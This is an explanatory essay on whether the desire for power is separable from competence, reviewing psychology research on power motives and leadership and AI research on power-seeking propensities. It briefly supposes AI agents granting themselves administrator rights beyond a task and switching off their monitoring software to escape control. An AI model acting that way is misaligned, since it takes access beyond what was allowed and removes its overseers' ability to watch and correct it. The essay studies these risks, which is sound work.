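# Is the desire for power separable from competence? Evidence from people and AI agents

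## What does it mean for power motivation to be separable from competence?

Power motivation is a lasting tendency to want influence or control over other people or events. Competence is how well a person performs a given task or role, and intelligence is one part of it. Psychologists have studied how the two are related in people, mainly managers and political leaders. AI safety researchers similarly ask whether trained AI systems become more inclined to gather control as they get better at their work.

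An engineer who is the best in the firm at working out why a bridge design will fail might twice turn down the job of running the department. A sales manager might campaign three years for a management job, enjoy the authority, and run the team badly, so that good people leave and nobody brings bad news. Both examples are invented, but research on motives describes people much like them. In *Implicit motives*, a handbook chapter on motives that operate outside awareness, Schultheiss and Köllner (2021) describe people who get satisfaction from mastering hard tasks on their own terms. Such people often excel as entrepreneurs but perform worse in jobs that consist of delegating, brokering compromises and making personnel decisions, because this work doesn't appeal to them. Schultheiss and Köllner also describe power-motivated leaders who fall for flattery from subordinates and decide autocratically,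 though they report that power-motivated people more often reach the top of large hierarchies.

An engineer who is good with bridges may not be good at running a department, so the refusal may deprive the firm of a good manager or spare it a bad one. Leader emergence means coming to be treated as, or appointed, the leader of a group. Leader effectiveness is how well a group does because of who leads it. *A theoretical integration of leader emergence and leadership effectiveness* (2023) calls the mismatches between them "over-emergence", which fits the sales manager, and "under-emergence", which fits the engineer if the engineer would have led well. Desire is different from both emergence and effectiveness. A group can choose a reluctant person as its leader, or pass over someone who badly wants to lead.

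### Capability and propensity in AI systems

Researchers who test AI systems make a similar distinction between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Propensities show when a system has several options. In an AI agent, power-seeking means acquiring or keeping resources, permissions or control beyond what the assigned task needs. For example, if a user asks an agent to correct one file and it first gives itself administrator rights over the whole server, that counts as power-seeking regardless of why the agent did it.

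Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the contrast a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a test item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's level, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how steeply success rises, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. More θ never hurts. For a propensity, each item has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and success is likely only between them:

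P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where A is a scaling factor that brings the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the formula turns back into the one for capability. Power fits the two-sided picture fairly well: an agent that never requests a permission will fail tasks that need one, and an agent that always requests more will take too much.

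Performance is an imperfect measure of capability because it also depends on what a person or model is inclined to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to shift the propensities of models from six families, and found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently when their propensities differed. Likewise, a manager may perform poorly because they lack the skill, or because they have it but dislike using it. A study that measures competence by performance and correlates it with motivation is therefore partly correlating motivation with itself.

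Whether power-seeking is separable from capability affects what AI safety tests have to measure. If AI systems become power-seeking as they become more capable, capability tests already give evidence of danger; otherwise, disposition has to be tested separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats capability and disposition as distinct conditions for people to lose control of an AI system, which would need both sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, in a setting that gave it the opportunity.

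### Imagining them apart, and finding them apart

"Separable" can mean at least three things, and arguments often slide from one to another.

Conceptual separability means that one can imagine either trait without the other. This is a weak claim, and the examples of the engineer and the sales manager are enough to establish it. The orthogonality thesis, a well-known claim about AI, is of this type. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states it roughly as the view that intelligence has no intrinsic relationship to final goals, meaning the ends that an agent values for their own sake. Someone can accept that and still expect current training methods to produce systems in which ability and a desire for control grow together.

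Statistical separability means that power motivation and competence are only weakly correlated across individuals. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation coefficient, r. They express each person's two scores as the number of standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below average, multiply the two numbers, and average the products over everyone. The result ranges from −1 to +1. On a plot of the two scores, the points fall on a rising straight line at +1 and a falling one at −1. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other.

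The square of r is the shared variance, the proportion of the spread in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An r of 0.3 gives only 9 per cent, but it still reflects a modest tendency for the two traits to go together. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 60 in every 100 people with above-average motivation are also above average in competence, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated.

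A low r can also mislead, partly because r measures only straight-line relations. If managers with a moderate desire for power do best and those at both extremes do worse, r may be close to zero even though the motive matters a good deal.

Another is range restriction: in a sample of similar people, a correlation shrinks. Suppose ability and desire for power correlate at 0.5 among all working adults, but a researcher studies one firm that hires so selectively that ability varies only half as much among its staff. The usual formula for this case is

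r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

where u is the ratio of the two spreads, here 0.5. The correlation inside the firm comes out at about 0.28, and the shared variance falls from 25 per cent to 8. Nothing about the people has changed. A comparison confined to the strongest AI models runs into the same problem, and with AI there are few "individuals" to begin with, several of them often from one company and built in much the same way.

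Selection can even create a correlation between unrelated traits. Suppose a firm has 400 employees, 100 in each combination of able or not and ambitious or not, so ability and ambition are uncorrelated. The firm promotes everyone who has at least one of the two traits. Among the 300 new managers, all the unambitious ones are able but only half the ambitious ones are, which gives a correlation of −0.5. Someone who saw only the managers would wrongly conclude that ambitious employees tend to be less able.

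### Changing one and leaving the other alone

Two traits are causally separable if someone could change one while the other stayed fixed. This may be true in only one direction. It may be possible to teach a skill without increasing the desire for power, yet impossible to reduce that desire without harming the skill. A near-zero correlation between the traits does not establish separability in either direction. Suppose a firm has four managers, and each point of desire for power adds one point of competence because managers who want authority practise using it. If the less eager managers happen to have had better training, that training could offset the effect and leave the correlation near zero.

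| Manager | Desire for power | Points from training | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The eager pair score 7 and 9 on competence, and so do the others, so the correlation between desire and competence is exactly zero. But lowering D's desire by one point would reduce D's competence from 9 to 8. The traits look independent only because the difference in training cancels the effect of desire.

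A correlation between power motivation and competence also doesn't show that they are inseparable. For example, a privileged upbringing might give people both a good education and the habit of expecting to be in charge. The traits would then correlate, but a course could reduce the habit without affecting the education.

Only an intervention, or something that closely imitates one, can settle the causal claim. As Amari points out in *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?*, a correlational "effect size" does not capture cause and effect. Research on leadership has far more correlations than interventions. In Amari's review, the pooled work on leaders' individual differences has a combined sample of 640,388, compared with 18,402 for the pooled laboratory and field experiments.

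Researchers can change an AI model's prompt or training and then measure its power motivation and competence again, whereas they cannot rerun a person's upbringing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted models' propensities in this way, but the four they tested (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge) did not include power. The later battery by Romero and colleagues covers 28 propensities and distinguishes the need for power, a tendency to seek personal impact or control, from valuing power, a tendency to treat status and control as desirable ends. Psychologists make this distinction for people, but Romero and colleagues leave open whether it holds for artificial agents.

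### Power for what, and over whom?

Instrumental power-seeking is seeking power because it helps with another goal, and intrinsic power-seeking is seeking it for its own sake. A nurse who applies to run the ward to fix the night rota will lose interest if somebody else fixes it, but a nurse who likes being the person everyone has to ask will still want the job.

People who want power for its own sake and people who want it as a means to something else look alike on the day they apply for a position, and the same is true of AI agents. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) begin *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by contrasting agents that seek power to achieve the objectives people give them with agents that have human-like instincts for it. Most of the worry about AI concerns power sought as a means. Tarsney describes power as a candidate for a "convergent" instrumental goal, one that is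 useful for a very wide range of final goals. Resources, information and remaining in operation help with almost any goal.

The distinction bears directly on separability, because instrumental power-seeking gives competence a way in. An agent with no taste for power at all might seek more of it simply by getting better at working out what would help. An intrinsic taste has no such built-in link to skill. (Whether intelligence itself brings a drive to dominate is in dispute; Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that it does not.)

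Still, an agent can recognize that power would be useful without seeking it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values the welfare of others and the rule of law. Greater competence at spotting useful means therefore leads to power-seeking only in an agent whose other values do not prevent it.

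"Power" can mean influence over others or freedom from their influence, and people may want the two to very different degrees. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) found, across nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, that gaining autonomy satisfied people's desire for power but gaining influence did not. If that is right, the engineer who refuses promotion may want power quite strongly, and may refuse because running a department would mean less autonomy.

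Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, built a questionnaire that scores influence and autonomy separately, with items such as "People take orders from me" for influence and "I can ignore others when I make my decisions" for autonomy. It measures how much power people feel they have, not how much they want. Among 275 American undergraduates, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.01), though the correlation varied across samples. That alone would be only a statistical result about some students, but Kim and May also ran an experiment that changed each feeling independently of the other, which is evidence of causal separability.

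AI agents can gain power either by controlling others or by escaping others' control. An agent that switches off its monitoring software escapes some control without gaining any over other people, so a test that measures only attempts to command others would miss it. In people, the implicit power motive, or n Power, covers both kinds of power. Schultheiss and Köllner define it as a capacity to take pleasure in having an impact on others and to find others' impact on oneself unpleasant. They add that having an impact is not the same as dominating. Psychologists score this motive from stories that people write about pictures, so a person can be high in n Power and sincerely deny any wish to be in charge.

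## How do psychologists measure the desire for power?

Psychologists measure power motivation in two main ways. They use questionnaires to ask people how much they want power, which measures the explicit power motive. They also have people make up stories and count how often the characters pursue power, which measures the implicit power motive, or n Power. Scores on the two measures barely correlate, so whether power motivation goes with competence may depend on which measure a researcher used.

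Questionnaires are much quicker to use. A common one is the Dominance scale of the Personality Research Form, which has 16 true-or-false statements. Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues (2009), in *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?*, give "I feel confident when directing the activities of others" as a typical item. But a person can feel confident about directing others because they are good at it, and still not enjoy it, so an item like this partly measures competence, or at least people's belief in their own competence. The story method arose from a different concern, its inventors' doubt that people can observe their own motives at all.

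### The Picture Story Exercise

In the Picture Story Exercise, a participant looks at a picture of people in an everyday situation for about ten seconds. The picture then disappears, and the participant has about five minutes to write a story about it. Printed prompts ask who the people are, what happened before, what they want and what will happen next. *Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007) recommends at least four or five pictures and no more than eight, because later stories give less valid scores, probably because participants get tired. It also advises experimenters not to call the exercise a test and to keep any stopwatch out of sight, since social pressure can distort the scores.

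The pictures have to be fairly ambiguous. Almost everyone would write about fighting if they saw one boxer punching another, so that picture would not separate people who care about power from people who don't. If the boxer is staring into space, one person may write about a knockout and another about him looking forward to an evening with his girlfriend. Pictures also differ in which motives they bring out. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2001) collected stories from 428 German students for *Assessment of Implicit Motives With a Research Version of the TAT*. Stories about a picture of a ship's captain contained an average of 1.16 power images. Stories about a picture of an architect at a desk averaged only 0.22, because most people noticed the framed photograph on the desk and wrote about a man missing his family.

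Coders then go through the stories with a manual that the psychologist David Winter published in 1994. It has six categories of power imagery, shown here with invented examples.

| What a character does or wants to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Take strong, forceful action | "She threw the lawyer out of the house." |
| Control or regulate | "The foreman searches every bag at the gate." |
| Influence or persuade | "He tried to talk his brother out of the wedding." |
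| Give help or advice nobody asked for | "She explained to the new manager how to run the shop." |
| Impress others | "He wore the medal so the whole club would notice." |
| Stir strong emotions in others | "Her speech left half the room in tears." |

Suppose a participant writes, "The captain is trying to persuade the passenger to give up the trip." A coder gives that sentence one point for power, in the influence category. "The captain tells the passenger that the trip takes six hours" gets no points, because the captain is only passing on information. If the captain hopes to make the fastest crossing ever, the coder scores achievement instead. Coders should leave an image unscored if they can't name its category, however relevant it seems.

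These rules make n Power broader than the everyday idea of wanting power. A character who makes people laugh or gives unwanted advice earns points, while one who merely holds a high position, such as a judge, does not. (Researchers often also count the word "not" as a measure of restraint, which comes up again in research on managers.)

Trainee coders practise on stories that an expert has already scored, until their agreement with the expert reaches 85 per cent. To calculate agreement, researchers double the number of images that both coders found and divide by the sum of the two coders' totals. If one coder finds 10 images, the other finds 12 and they have 9 in common, agreement is 18/22, or 82 per cent. Sentences in which neither coder found anything don't count, because they would inflate the figure. Coders in Schultheiss and Brunstein's studies averaged 87 per cent agreement for power.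 Even an experienced coder needs two to five minutes per story, so coding six stories from each of 80 participants takes 16 to 40 hours.

### Where the scoring rules came from

David McClelland and colleagues developed the basic method in 1953 to measure the achievement motive. They aroused the motive in some people and not in others, had everyone write stories, and looked for themes that appeared more often in the aroused group. They then used those themes as scoring categories. Researchers built some later scoring systems the same way and others by comparing groups they expected to differ in the motive being measured.

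Schultheiss and Pang describe a later example of such an experiment, by Schultheiss, Wirth and Stanton. One group watched a film meant to arouse power motivation, another a film meant to arouse affiliation (the desire for friendly relationships) and a third a neutral film. All participants wrote stories before and after the film. The study was about hormones, and the researchers used existing scoring rules to check that the films had worked. To build a scoring system, researchers instead assume that the situation aroused the motive and use the stories to find out how it shows.

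Arousal experiments give the categories a causal basis that most questionnaires lack, since questionnaire writers usually start from their own idea of what the motive involves. But using the scores to compare people also assumes that the themes which increase when a situation arouses the motive are more common in people whose motive is always stronger. The experiments don't test this assumption, so researchers also need to check whether the scores predict behaviour. There is some evidence that they do. Schultheiss and Pang report that in a persuasion task, n Power predicted people's gestures, facial expressions and fluency of speech, but not the content of their arguments.

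The scoring system for power has also changed over time. Joseph Veroff's original 1957 version defined the motive as a concern with controlling the means of influence. Its scores predicted assertive behaviour only in some conditions, and researchers concluded that it measured a fear of weakness. High scorers, on this reading, wanted control so that other people could not control them. Winter's 1973 revision shifted the emphasis to having an impact, and the 1994 manual is a shortened version of that revision. So "n Power" in an older study may be closer to a desire for autonomy than for influence.

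### Story length, verbal ability and intelligence

People who write longer stories have more opportunities to mention power, so without a correction the exercise would partly measure how much people write. Story length correlated with n Power at 0.42 in the German sample and at 0.44 among the 323 American students in *Assessing Implicit Motives in U.S. College Students* (Pang and Schultheiss, 2005).

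One correction is to count power images per thousand words. Another is to work out what score would be typical for a story of that length and see how far the person is above or below it. For their six pictures, Schultheiss and Brunstein give the formula

z = 0.224 + 0.469p − 0.00422w,

where p is the number of power images, w is the number of words and z is the corrected score in standard deviations from the average. Suppose two people each produce five power images. If one of them used 400 words, the corrected score is 0.88 above average. If the other used 700, it is 0.39 below.

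Longer stories score higher on n Power partly because they have more room for power images. In *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008) had 90 students write stories on two occasions, by hand or on a keyboard. Typing presumably doesn't increase people's interest in power, but the typed stories were about a third longer and generally contained more power images. After correction for length, the typed and handwritten scores did not differ.

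There is little evidence on whether n Power correlates with intelligence. Neither Schultheiss and Brunstein nor Pang and Schultheiss gave their participants an intelligence test. Word count is only a rough substitute even for verbal fluency, since people also write more if they type fast or enjoy the task.

Correcting n Power scores for story length makes it harder to study whether the desire for power is separable from competence. The formula is designed to remove any correlation between n Power and story length in the sample it came from. If corrected scores are then unrelated to a test of verbal ability, the correction may have produced some of that result. And if people who want to have an impact write more for that reason, the correction also removes part of the motive from the score.

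### How reliable are the scores?

Scorers agree well, which shows that they apply the manual in the same way, but not that a story is good evidence about its writer. Internal consistency is the extent to which people who write a lot about power in one story also do so in the others. Psychologists usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when all the items rank people in the same order and close to 0 when the items have nothing in common. Alpha is usually between 0.20 and 0.50 for the Picture Story Exercise, and was 0.81 for the Dominance questionnaire in the 2009 study.

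Critics have attacked the exercise for this since at least the 1970s. In classical test theory, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. An alpha of 0.35, if used as the reliability, gives a maximum correlation of 0.59.

Scores are steadier from one occasion to another than from one picture to another. Schultheiss and Pang pooled the available retest studies and found that the average correlation between two sessions followed

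r = 0.71 − 0.13 × log₁₀(d),

where d is the number of days between them. Each tenfold increase in the interval lowers the correlation by 0.13, which gives about 0.60 after a week, 0.37 after a year and 0.25 after ten years. Single studies can fall well short of that. When Schultheiss, Liening and Schad retested their 90 students after two weeks, the correlation for power was 0.39, and the formula gives 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.39 means that about 63 in every 100 people who are above average the first time are above average again, compared with 50 by chance. That may be good enough for comparing groups, but it is a poor basis for judging an individual.

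The best-known defence comes from John Atkinson, who worked with McClelland. He argued that a motive works a little like hunger. Writing a story full of power imagery satisfies the motive for a while, so the next story contains less of that imagery, and then the motive builds up again. Stories by the same person should therefore differ even if the underlying motive never changes. Atkinson and colleagues ran computer simulations in which stable motives did produce low internal consistency. Reuman's 1982 study of achievement motivation in 61 male students seemed to confirm the idea. Among students whose scores varied a lot between stories, the motive correlated at 0.62 with the number of arithmetic problems they attempted, compared with 0.20 among students with steadier scores.

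This defence did badly in a more direct test. Tuerlinckx, De Boeck and Lens (2002), in *Measuring Needs With the Thematic Apperception Test*, fitted several statistical models to stories by 715 men and 904 women. If Atkinson was right, expressing the achievement motive in one story should have made it less likely to appear in the next. They found no general effect of this kind, and the model that included one was the least suitable. The best model, for power as well as achievement, assumed that some stories reveal nothing about the writer's motive. For achievement, the share was about a third. This favours the critics, because if a third of the stories are uninformative, the test is effectively a third shorter.

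Schultheiss, Liening and Schad also reject Atkinson's explanation, and suggest that people respond to particular situations in stable ways. One person may think of power whenever two people are arguing, and another when a couple are alone together. If so, each person's pattern of high and low scores across the eight pictures should repeat from one test to the next. It did, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.21 between a person's two patterns for power. Stable responses to situations therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but a great deal of noise remains.

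Atkinson's idea still has supporters. Lang (2014), in *A dynamic Thurstonian item response theory of motive expression*, built a newer model on dynamic theories of motivation and fitted it to data from 1957. Data simulated from the model had a reliability of 0.74 even though alpha was as low as in the real stories, so a low alpha doesn't have to mean that a test is unreliable. But the 0.74 holds only if people write stories as the model assumes, and Tuerlinckx and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they do. The retest correlations are a better defence of the test's reliability because they don't depend on any theory about how motives rise and fall.

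### Why do stories and questionnaires disagree?

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples with 6,151 people. For power, they estimated a correlation of 0.038 between story scores and self-reports (95 per cent confidence interval −0.055 to 0.131), using only 20 of the samples, with 2,282 people. Even at the top of that interval, the two measures would share less than 2 per cent of their variance. The correlations for achievement (0.139) and affiliation (0.116) were slightly higher, but the intervals overlap, so power may not be a special case.

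McClelland and colleagues argued in 1989 that people have two separate motivational systems. One is emotional, and people acquire it early in life, without words. The other consists of the values and goals people ascribe to themselves, which are shaped more by language and social expectations. On this view, there is no reason to expect scores on measures of the two systems to match.

The weak correlation between story scores and questionnaires could also mean that at least one of the measures is poor. Random error pulls any correlation towards zero, and story scores contain a lot of it. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for error, but they used agreement between scorers, which averaged about 0.86, as the reliability of the stories. This overstates reliability, because two scorers can agree perfectly about a story that reveals nothing about its writer. A stronger correction would assume a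 reliability of 0.35 for the stories, in line with the usual alpha, and 0.75 for the questionnaires. Dividing the uncorrected correlation of 0.026 by √(0.35 × 0.75) gives about 0.05, and the same correction raises the upper end of the interval to about 0.19. So random error alone is probably not hiding a strong relationship.

Systematic error is harder to rule out. People may play down their desire for power on questionnaires because it is unattractive to admit. Researchers may also have published selectively. The correlations in Köllner and Schultheiss's collection shrink with the year of publication. They suspect that early researchers, who hoped to replace the stories with a cheaper measure, tended to publish only the studies in which stories and questionnaires agreed. More recent researchers may be tempted to do the opposite, because a correlation near zero now confirms the leading theory.

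Another explanation is that the two methods are too different to compare, since one uses pictures and the other uses general statements about oneself. Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues tested this in 2009 with 190 students. The students wrote stories about eight pictures. Later in the session they saw the same pictures again, imagined being one of the people shown, and answered 14 true-or-false items about what they would think, feel or try to do. The items, such as "I would try to control the other person(s)," followed the categories in Winter's manual.

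Power scores from the stories correlated at 0.18 with the matched questionnaire and at 0.02 with the ordinary Dominance scale. Schultheiss and colleagues suspect that even the 0.18 correlation was due to chance, because an overall test across all three motives found no significant overlap. They conclude that the two kinds of motive really are independent.

The result for power is less clear. The matched questionnaire correlated at 0.18 with the stories and only 0.20 with the Dominance scale, which is another questionnaire. Random error also matters more here. With a reliability of 0.40 for the stories (about what the same eight pictures gave in 2008) and 0.64 for the matched questionnaire, the correlation of 0.18 would correct to about 0.36. The two-systems view still fits the evidence as a whole better, because the pooled correlation stays small even after the harsher correction. But one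 study of 190 students can't rule out a modest link between what people say about wanting power and what they write about it. Either way, researchers can't substitute one measure for the other.

### Automated scoring

Language models now do much of the scoring that used to take coders weeks. In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025), Nilsson, Runge and colleagues trained models on 85,028 sentences that experts had already coded. For power, the agreement between models and experts was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nilsson and colleagues put the average for a single human coder in earlier studies at 0.75. When a model and the original coder strongly disagreed, new human coders chose the model's coding 85 per cent of the time. The models also reproduced the results of two classic arousal experiments, which is a better check than agreement alone because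 the scoring rules came from such experiments.

Other groups have built similar tools. The model in *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* scored stories about as accurately as expert coders, including translated stories. *Motivational Computing* (Ring, 2026) describes a model that was trained on more than 350,000 sentences but still has trouble with idioms and metaphors, and Ring recommends that researchers keep checking its scores by hand. General-purpose chatbots have been tested less on power imagery. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026), scores from the best chatbots, including GPT-5, correlated with experts' scores at 0.60 to 0.68, but the study used a clinical scoring scheme that does not cover n Power. The study also scored stories written by AI models.

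Automated scoring makes larger studies practical, including ones that give the same people an intelligence test. It doesn't fix the low internal consistency, which comes from the stories rather than the scoring, and participants still get tired after about eight pictures. Researchers may also be tempted to use the models on text that wasn't written in response to a picture. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) applies Nilsson and colleagues' models to online posts to study mental health. Winter intended the manual for speeches and interviews as well as stories, but someone who posts about a dispute with a landlord will mention control and persuasion because of the dispute, and may have no particular desire for power.

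## Are the people who want to lead, or who come to lead, the most able?

The people who want to lead, or who come to lead, are mostly not the most able. People who want to lead are on average very slightly more intelligent than people who don't. People who become leaders are somewhat more intelligent than people who don't, but intelligence explains only a small part of who becomes a leader. Wanting to lead also helps people become leaders, partly because dominant people seem more competent than they are.

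### Do intelligent people want power more?

Most of the evidence comes from personality questionnaires. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled correlations between dozens of personality traits and general mental ability, which is roughly what an IQ test measures. Dominance, the trait on their list closest to an explicit desire for power, correlated with ability at 0.09, or 0.11 after correcting for random error in both measures.

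| Trait | Samples | People | Correlation with ability | Corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 159 | 418,630 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Assertiveness | 11 | 2,061 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Ambition | 78 | 46,473 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Narcissism | 15 | 8,609 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Self-esteem | 127 | 434,320 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Managerial potential | 17 | 7,831 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.11 means that dominance and ability share about 1 per cent of their variance. If both follow a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average in ability (an IQ of about 130) would be expected to be 0.11 × 2 = 0.22 standard deviations above average in dominance. People of that ability would still vary in dominance nearly as much as people in general. Such a person has about a 14 per cent chance of being in the top tenth for dominance, which starts at 1.28 standard deviations above average. The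 chance is 10 per cent for people in general and about 7 per cent for someone two standard deviations below average in ability.

Very intelligent people are about twice as likely to be highly dominant as people of very low intelligence, but six out of seven very intelligent people are not highly dominant. This is compatible with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that the smartest people are not the ones who want to dominate, but not with the idea that wanting to dominate is a sign of low intelligence.

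Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, warn that one very large study, Project Talent, can sway the pooled results, and that some correlations shrink without it. Project Talent tested American high-school students in 1960. It probably accounts for most of the 418,630 people in the dominance figure, since Stanek and Ones have 357,568 people from only 17 samples for another trait, compassion. If so, the 0.09 mostly describes one generation of teenagers.

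The results for fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, provide a rough check. Those 83 samples total only 75,193 people, too few to include Project Talent, and dominance correlated with fluid ability at 0.05. The relationship is therefore small with or without Project Talent, and 0.11 may be an overestimate.

Dominance questionnaires also partly measure confidence, and self-esteem correlates with ability about twice as strongly as dominance does. Some of the 0.09 correlation may therefore reflect confidence rather than desire for power. These figures don't apply to n Power, which is scored from stories, because story scores and questionnaire scores barely correlate.

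The correlation between ambition and ability varied much more from sample to sample than the one between dominance and ability. Stanek and Ones estimate that, after correction, it lies between −0.16 and 0.29 in 80 per cent of populations. Ambitious people may well be a little less able than their colleagues in some workplaces and a little more able in others. Managerial potential, measured by scales designed to identify people who would manage well, has a higher correlation with ability than either trait. People who look promising as managers are therefore more clearly above average in ability than people who like to dominate.

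Someone can be dominant at home and have no interest in a management job. In *Motivation to lead*, Badura, Grijalva and colleagues (2020) examined the narrower question of who wants leadership roles, using 1,154 effect sizes from 100 studies. They distinguish three types of motivation. Affective-identity motivation means enjoying leadership and seeing oneself as a leader. Social-normative motivation is a sense of duty to lead. Noncalculative motivation is a willingness to lead without weighing the disadvantages. The three were only modestly correlated, so treating the desire to lead as a single trait is somewhat misleading. The background factors in their model included cognitive ability, gender, personality and experience. Motivation to lead partly explained how these factors were related to becoming a leader and to doing the job well.

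Bergner (2020) notes in *Being Smart Is Not Enough* that some studies with long follow-ups or large samples found no simple link between intelligence and planning to lead, while a recent meta-analysis found a direct one. In Bergner's own study of 231 students, those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to say two years later that they intended to become business leaders. How much the students liked enterprising and social activities explained another 15 per cent of the variation in their intentions.

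### What happens when the most eager people take charge?

In ordinary workplaces, the eager people who become managers have also passed a selection process. Comparing them with other managers is therefore weak evidence of whether eagerness is a good reason to choose someone. In *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they controlled how people became managers. Weidmann and colleagues' 2025 discussion paper describes the design and results in detail.

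The participants were 555 students, with an average age of 25, recruited through the University of Essex. They first took tests on their own. Some tests measured fluid intelligence, skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and "economic decision-making", the ability to allocate resources well. Others were made up of the numerical, spatial and analytical problems that the teams would later work on.

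In the laboratory, the experimenters explained what managers would do and how they would be paid, then asked participants to rate how much they wanted the job from 1 to 10. The people with the highest ratings became managers in 20 of the 39 sessions, and the experimenters chose managers by lottery in the other 19. Participants didn't know which method their session would use when they answered. Almost half of the managers chosen by rating had given a 10, while the lottery managers' ratings were spread fairly evenly across the scale.

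Each manager then led four different teams in turn, each with two workers. A team had eight minutes for the problems, including two short breaks, and its score was its lowest score on any of the three types, so strong numerical work couldn't make up for neglected spatial problems. Managers decided who worked on what and could change the assignments at any time. Only the manager's screen showed the overall score, but it didn't show which type of problem was holding the team back, so the manager had to ask the workers.

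To separate good management from good puzzle-solving, Weidmann and colleagues predicted each team's score from its members' solo results:

G = aM + bW + e.

Here G is the team's score, M is the manager's score on the solo problems, W is the workers' average score, and a and b are weights estimated from the data. The remainder, e, is how much better or worse the team did than expected from its members' skills. A single e could reflect luck or how well those particular people got on. Averaging e over a manager's four teams gives an estimate of the manager's contribution.

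Having a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.28 if the manager's own puzzle-solving is included. Improving the workers' skills by one standard deviation raised the score by 0.27.

Teams with self-promoted managers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams with managers chosen by lottery, and about 0.10 lower after adjustment for differences in skill, personality and experience. The gap is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the adjusted gap means the average team with a self-promoted manager would have beaten 46 per cent of the teams with lottery managers.

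The gap is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the unadjusted difference of about 0.27 worse to 0.02 better. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the calculation treats the four teams each manager led as independent. The experiment is good evidence that the eager managers were not noticeably better than people picked at random, but weaker evidence that they were worse.

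The people who most wanted the job tended to be extraverted and to like taking risks. One standard deviation more extraversion went with 0.49 more points on the ten-point scale, and the same increase in appetite for risk went with 0.42. The figures for fluid intelligence and economic decision-making were only 0.23 and 0.21, and either could be due to chance. The ratings had a standard deviation of 3, so the 0.23 points for fluid intelligence is about 0.08 standard deviations, close to what Stanek and Ones found for dominance and general ability in a completely different kind of data. But among the 265 men in this analysis, better decision-makers wanted the job noticeably more (0.60 points), and so did those who had done better on the solo problems (0.43). Among the 244 women, neither skill made a clear difference, but those with higher fluid intelligence wanted the job more (0.42).

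Doing the job well depended on other traits. Among the 90 lottery managers, performance correlated at 0.22 with fluid intelligence and 0.23 with economic decision-making. It was almost unrelated to extraversion (−0.07) and appetite for risk (0.07). An employer who relied on volunteers would therefore get more extraverts and risk-takers without getting better managers. Weidmann and colleagues also used the lottery managers' results to simulate choosing managers by their economic decision-making scores. In the simulation, these managers were 0.7 standard deviations better than self-promoted ones, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations in team score.

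This explains why eager people weren't better managers, but not why they might be worse. Weidmann and colleagues suspect overconfidence, particularly about social skills, which may lead managers to concentrate on their own behaviour and neglect their teammates. After the last round, managers rated their performance against their peers'. Compared with how well they had actually managed, people who had wanted the job overrated themselves by 0.41 standard deviations more than other managers did. Among the self-promoted managers, those who called themselves good with people tended to be worse at reading emotions (r = −0.37), and those who called themselves extraverts tended to manage less well (r = −0.23).

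The evidence for overconfidence is fairly good, but it is less clear that overconfidence about social skills lowered performance. Among lottery managers, skill at reading emotions was unrelated to performance (−0.02), so misjudging it may not have mattered much. Selection could also have produced some of the negative correlation between extraversion and performance. An extravert may volunteer to manage almost anything, while a quiet person who gives the job a 10 may have a more specific reason, such as being good at this kind of task. If so, the quiet volunteers would do better even if extraversion did no harm.

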